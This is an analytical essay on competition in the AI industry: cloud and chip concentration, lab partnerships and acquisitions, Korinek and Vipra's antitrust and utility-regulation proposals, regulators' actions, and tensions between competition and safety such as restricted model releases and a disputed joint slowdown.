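Microsoft needed OpenAI's models, which is one reason to doubt that it would have stifled OpenAI. In August 2026, about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue still depended on OpenAI, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). Microsoft could become less restrained as its own models improve. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes the company's effort to compete with OpenAI directly. By then, however, OpenAI could use other cloud providers.

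Labs can impose exclusive terms too. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI insisted that its investors, including Nvidia, agree not to invest in its rivals.

### Nvidia's position in chips

A lab with a choice of cloud providers may still depend on one chip supplier. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the main type of chip used to train and run AI models. In a talk that November, Korinek put Nvidia's share at 92% and its gross margin at 75%, according to Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*. A 75% margin means Nvidia sold its products for about four times what they cost to produce.

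It is hard to tell from such estimates whether Nvidia's position has weakened. The OECD's 2026 brief still relies on an estimate for 2023 of 90% of GPUs, so the lower numbers may reflect different definitions. GPU shares also leave out Google's own AI chips, which aren't GPUs. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft use more chips of their own design, Nvidia can lose influence over AI while keeping nearly all of the GPU market.

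Nvidia can also influence competition among its customers when chips are scarce. Vipra and Korinek report that it gave CoreWeave, a new cloud company, preferential access to chips to make the cloud market more competitive. This helped CoreWeave, but it also showed how much a new company's prospects could depend on Nvidia.

### Deals for staff, tools and customers

Some deals between large technology companies and AI labs combined hiring with licensing instead of a formal takeover. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders and most of its staff, and paid the company $650m for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra call these "acquisitions-by-proxy", because the buyer gets much of what makes a start-up valuable while leaving the company in place.

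SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and later acquired Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, which it had renamed Grok Build by early December, according to DevOps.com. SpaceX therefore owns data centres, an AI lab and a tool through which programmers use AI models, and it could steer those programmers towards xAI's Grok and away from rival models. This integration has not put xAI in the lead, though.

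Companies are also buying services that make it easier to switch models. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to acquire OpenRouter, and Nvidia reportedly agreed to pay $12.9bn for Hugging Face, a site that distributes open-weight models, according to DualEntry's *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers*. Stripe has no frontier model to favour, but Nvidia would have a reason to promote models that run best on its chips.

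### Which path has more evidence behind it

The evidence for vertical integration is stronger than the evidence that the model market is tipping. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. Cloud computing is far more concentrated, with three providers holding 74% of the world market in 2023. The five largest US technology firms spent $400bn on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660bn in 2026.

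But vertical integration has not yet shut out independent labs. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell through several clouds, and the exclusive contract that worried Korinek and Vipra most has ended. On this evidence, a few large groups, each with access to chips, data centres, models and customers, look more likely than a single monopoly.

If the market goes through a shake-out, vertical integration could decide which firms survive. The OECD expects that vertically integrated firms with their own infrastructure may cope better than smaller rivals if financing becomes scarce. Google can fund its models from advertising profits, while OpenAI, whose costs far exceeded its revenue in 2025, depends on outside investors to cover its losses.

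## What the authors propose and where it conflicts with safety

In 2023 Vipra and Korinek proposed that competition authorities keep the market open to new firms and that regulators supervise the leading developers somewhat as they supervise electricity companies. Authorities can't remove economies of scale, so competition policy would target only what firms do to make entry harder than the technology already makes it. Utility-style rules would deal with the market power that remained.

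### Keeping the market open

Vipra and Korinek wanted regulators to check how a merger would affect the cost of inputs such as compute, rather than decide how many firms there should be. They also asked them to examine exclusive contracts and early access, because a company can gain influence over a lab without buying it. Finally, they wanted stronger powers to block acquisitions in advance, since the buyer may already have the start-up's technology by the time a court undoes a merger.

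Below-cost pricing is harder to police because authorities have to show that deep discounts are part of a plan to monopolise the market, and a lab that sells at a loss may just be trying to keep up with its rivals. Vipra and Korinek suggested that authorities start by regularly collecting cost data from the labs. They also wanted limits on non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival, since new labs often have to hire from the leaders.

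Korinek and Vipra saw breaking companies up as a last resort. They meant splitting them by function, and cited the break-up of the telephone company AT&T. In their three examples, authorities could bar investors in frontier labs from also investing in compute or search, stop labs from exclusively controlling their training data, or stop companies from making commercial use of certain kinds of AI research. None of these measures would split one frontier lab into two, so the economies of scale in training would be as strong as before.

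### Supervising developers like utilities

Vipra and Korinek suggested that frontier developers might need a licence, which they could lose if their models caused specified harms. Regulators could also make developers publish safety and performance information, report outages, protect privacy and accept audits. Developers would have to offer similar customers the same terms, as US electricity suppliers do, and could not favour their own apps over other firms'.

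Vipra and Korinek were less confident about price caps. A regulator can base a cap on a firm's costs or on a reasonable return on its investment, but it may not know the true costs or the right return. If the permitted return is too high, the firm gains by investing too much. If political pressure pushes the cap too low, the firm invests too little or lets quality fall. Costs in AI also change quickly. As an alternative, they mention letting the monopolist propose its own prices for approval.

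Even a regulator that knew the costs would have to predict sales to set a price cap. In the earlier illustration, with $1bn for training and $1 per unit, a cap of $2 covers the firm's costs only if it sells 1bn units. If it sells 500m, it loses $500m, and if it sells 2bn, it makes a $1bn profit. A cap can also become irrelevant if prices fall. After OpenAI's 92% price cut, a cap at GPT-4's original price would have been 12.5 times what customers were paying.

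Banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks. In their most unusual proposal, Vipra and Korinek suggested that regulators could similarly require frontier developers to invest proportionally in safety research, though they give no formula. The analogy is imperfect because bank capital absorbs losses dollar for dollar, and spending on safety research may achieve nothing. But if the rule covered every frontier developer, no lab could get ahead by cutting its safety budget below the minimum.

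The two parts of the programme can conflict. Vipra and Korinek warn that the cost of complying with regulation is largely fixed, so big firms bear it more easily. In the Cournot example where the market can support ten firms, rules that raised each firm's fixed cost by 21% would reduce that number to nine.

### How the proposals changed in 2024

By November 2024 there was no dominant lab to supervise. Korinek and Vipra instead matched their remedies to the forces that might produce one.

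| Force | Proposed remedy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data feedback loops | Public datasets, compulsory data sharing, or silos that keep data from one service out of others | Sharing conflicts with privacy law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation |
| User inertia | Common technical interfaces, and aggregators that offer several labs' models for one flat fee | Models behave differently even behind the same interface |
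| Intelligence feedback loop | Compulsory sharing of research, and quick outside access to the best models | Sharing may spread dangerous abilities and weaken the incentive to innovate |
| Vertical integration | Powers to stop harmful mergers earlier, and equal access for customers | Authorities must guess whether a start-up would have become a serious competitor |

Data sharing and silos both narrow the leader's advantage, but silos can do so by making the best model available to users worse. In the earlier invented example, where the leader scored 90 and the follower 50, pooling their data would raise both scores to about 91. A silo that left the leader with only as much data as the follower would cut its score to 50. Silos do, however, avoid passing personal data between companies.

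OpenRouter, a commercial service, already provides part of the remedy for user inertia, but requiring labs to share their research would take a law. Korinek and Vipra note that most labs published their findings on model design quite freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after which competition made them secretive. A lab that had to share its discoveries would have less reason to pay for research, though public funding could make up some of the loss.

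The 2024 paper omits five of the 2023 proposals: break-ups, price caps, operating licences, required safety spending and limits on non-compete clauses. Korinek and Vipra don't explain why. Dropping price caps makes sense if competition already holds prices close to running costs. Dropping licences and safety spending is harder to understand, because the 2023 case for them rested on the dangers of the technology as well as on monopoly.

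### The same rules for AI and people

Both versions propose that AI services should face the same rules on liability, professional licensing and ethics as the people they compete with. If a human adviser must meet a standard before giving financial advice, so should a chatbot. Without the same rules, AI services could win customers by avoiding the cost of complying with them, even if they were no better.

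Vipra and Korinek also wanted liability rules that don't push people to defer to a machine. In some US hospitals, nurses need a doctor's approval to override an algorithm's assessment and risk a penalty if the algorithm turns out to be right. But an arbitrator held one nurse responsible for a patient's death because she had not overridden an algorithm, and ordered her employer to pay damages.

Vipra and Korinek accepted that such rules might be costly enough to favour large firms, but thought they could also encourage specialised models for particular sectors, which would bring in more competitors. Equal treatment is probably easier to achieve in liability than in licensing, because a court can order a company to pay for bad advice, while a developer may replace a model a few months after a licensing board approves it.

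### What competition authorities have done

In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Department of Justice, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and the EU's competition commissioner issued a joint statement that raised some of the same concerns as Korinek and Vipra: control of key inputs, the spread of market power into AI, and partnerships between firms. Korinek and Vipra thought the authorities were keen not to repeat their slow response to digital platforms, but warned them against assuming that AI would pose the same problems.

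In January 2025, an FTC staff report examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It described contracts that gave the cloud companies a share of revenue and, in some cases, rights of consultation or control, and that committed the labs to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for labs to switch clouds and could expose their confidential information, but the report was a study and imposed no remedy. The kind of gap that worried Korinek and Vipra appeared in March 2025, when the UK authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control.

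A US court took stronger action in search, an older market. In September 2025, the judge in the Justice Department's case over Google's search monopoly barred Google from exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine and its Gemini app. He also ordered it to share some search data with competitors, which is close to the data-sharing remedy.

Korinek and Vipra thought the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on large "gatekeeper" platforms, might suit foundation models, but doubted that it would apply to them in time. A company has to meet the size criteria for three years, and ChatGPT completed its third full calendar year only at the end of 2025. The European Commission found other ways to apply the Act. In November 2025 it began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. In January 2026 it opened proceedings on rivals' access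 to the Android features that Gemini uses, and on whether chatbot providers could obtain Google's search data. Korinek and Vipra also warned that strict rules could delay new models in Europe, as had already happened with some from Google and Anthropic.

### Acting early or leaving the market alone

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) want much stronger intervention. They favour separating cloud computing from the businesses that build models and applications, a kind of measure that Vipra and Korinek treated as a last resort. They cite as precedent a 1906 US law that barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. They argue that separation is easier to enforce than equal treatment, since a regulator only has to check which businesses a company owns, not how it treats every customer.

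Korinek and Vipra also propose publicly owned computing, a research cloud that universities, non-profits and the government would own together, and a common interface that would let software written for one lab's model use another's. They want governments to act now because the industry's basic structure is stable even though the technology changes fast, and because waiting would give the leading firms time to build the political power to resist regulation.

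Goldstein and Salib reject the natural-monopoly argument, but think that even if AI were a natural monopoly, the best response might be to do nothing for now. They draw on work by economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which holds that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to push them forward but keep enough profit to reward success. A market with about four frontier labs and fast followers may be close to that point. Utility-style regulation would have officials choose a direction for AI when even leading researchers disagree about it. They also doubt that a public lab could outbid private ones for staff, given rumours that Meta had offered engineers $100m.

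Korinek and Vipra's argument is persuasive against price regulation, but it has little bearing on the proposal to separate the clouds, because they deliberately leave chips, cloud computing and vertical integration out of their analysis. They also agree that chips and cloud look much more concentrated than models. The case for separation has instead weakened because OpenAI and Anthropic can now both sell through several clouds. Google would also lose some of the savings from designing its chips, data centres and models together.

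### Why more competition may be less safe

Vipra and Korinek thought AI safety and market structure were connected. A lab that spends extra months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. In 2023 they wrote that if a race left society too little time to prepare, monopoly by a responsible developer would be preferable. Regulators might also find a few labs easier to monitor than many.

Open-weight models make the conflict worse because they are among the best protections against monopoly, yet developers can't recall them once people have downloaded them. Vipra and Korinek cite researchers who used the published weights of Meta's Llama to design attacks that also defeated the safety restrictions of ChatGPT and Claude.

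A monopolist has no rival to race, but concentration has its own dangers. A monopolist can use its profits to pay for more powerful models sooner and its buying power to secure scarce chips and staff. It also has more money and more reason to lobby its regulators. Vipra and Korinek therefore wanted safety rules regardless of the number of firms.

In 2024 Korinek and Vipra considered existing models quite safe for most purposes. They concluded that if AI came to pose serious risks, the benefits of a competitive market "may have to be sacrificed" to protect humanity. They didn't say how serious the risks would have to be, or who should decide.

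### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic made that decision for itself. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company feared its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely, and gave it only to selected organisations to strengthen their defences. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. Fixing them protects everyone who uses the software, including the partners' competitors.

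But Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and its advantages went beyond security. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it scored 80% on a test of searching long texts, against 38.7% for Anthropic's next best model. On graduate-level science questions, it was only 0.2 points ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The article compares Anthropic's mix of safety warnings and selective access with OpenAI's promotion of GPT-2 in 2019.

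Vipra and Korinek had called for careful oversight of early access, especially when the recipients have financial ties to the developer. Amazon and Google are both investors in Anthropic, and JPMorganChase competes with banks that were not among the launch partners. But Korinek and Vipra also proposed quick outside access to counter the intelligence feedback loop, and this would have required Anthropic to release a model it considered dangerous.

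The restriction looks reasonable on security grounds, and it probably harmed competition only modestly. The launch partners were using the model for defensive work, and nine weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use. A regulator could have made the restriction less unfair without ending it by requiring Anthropic to publish its criteria and admit any organisation that met them.

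### The dispute over a joint slowdown

In September 2026 the conflict spread from access to the pace of development. Loupia (2026) reported in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to slow down to make their models safer, and that US specialists feared an illegal agreement between competitors. Within days a lawsuit accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI of coordinating a slowdown, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026).

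AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). A senior US official, however, wanted to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). One position in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is that no exemption is needed, because existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation.

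The suspicion is understandable, because an agreement to delay better models can hurt customers much as an agreement to raise prices does, and it would save the labs money. A slowdown that covered only the leading labs might not last, because open-weight models are about four months behind. The leaders would soon want limits on their followers too, and those limits would protect the leaders' market position whether or not safety was the real motive.

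A government could instead set the same safety conditions for every frontier developer that sells in its market, so rivals would not have to agree among themselves. The licences Vipra and Korinek proposed in 2023 could have done this. Their 2024 paper accepts that competition may have to give way to safety but drops the licences, which leaves the leading labs more say over when that should happen.
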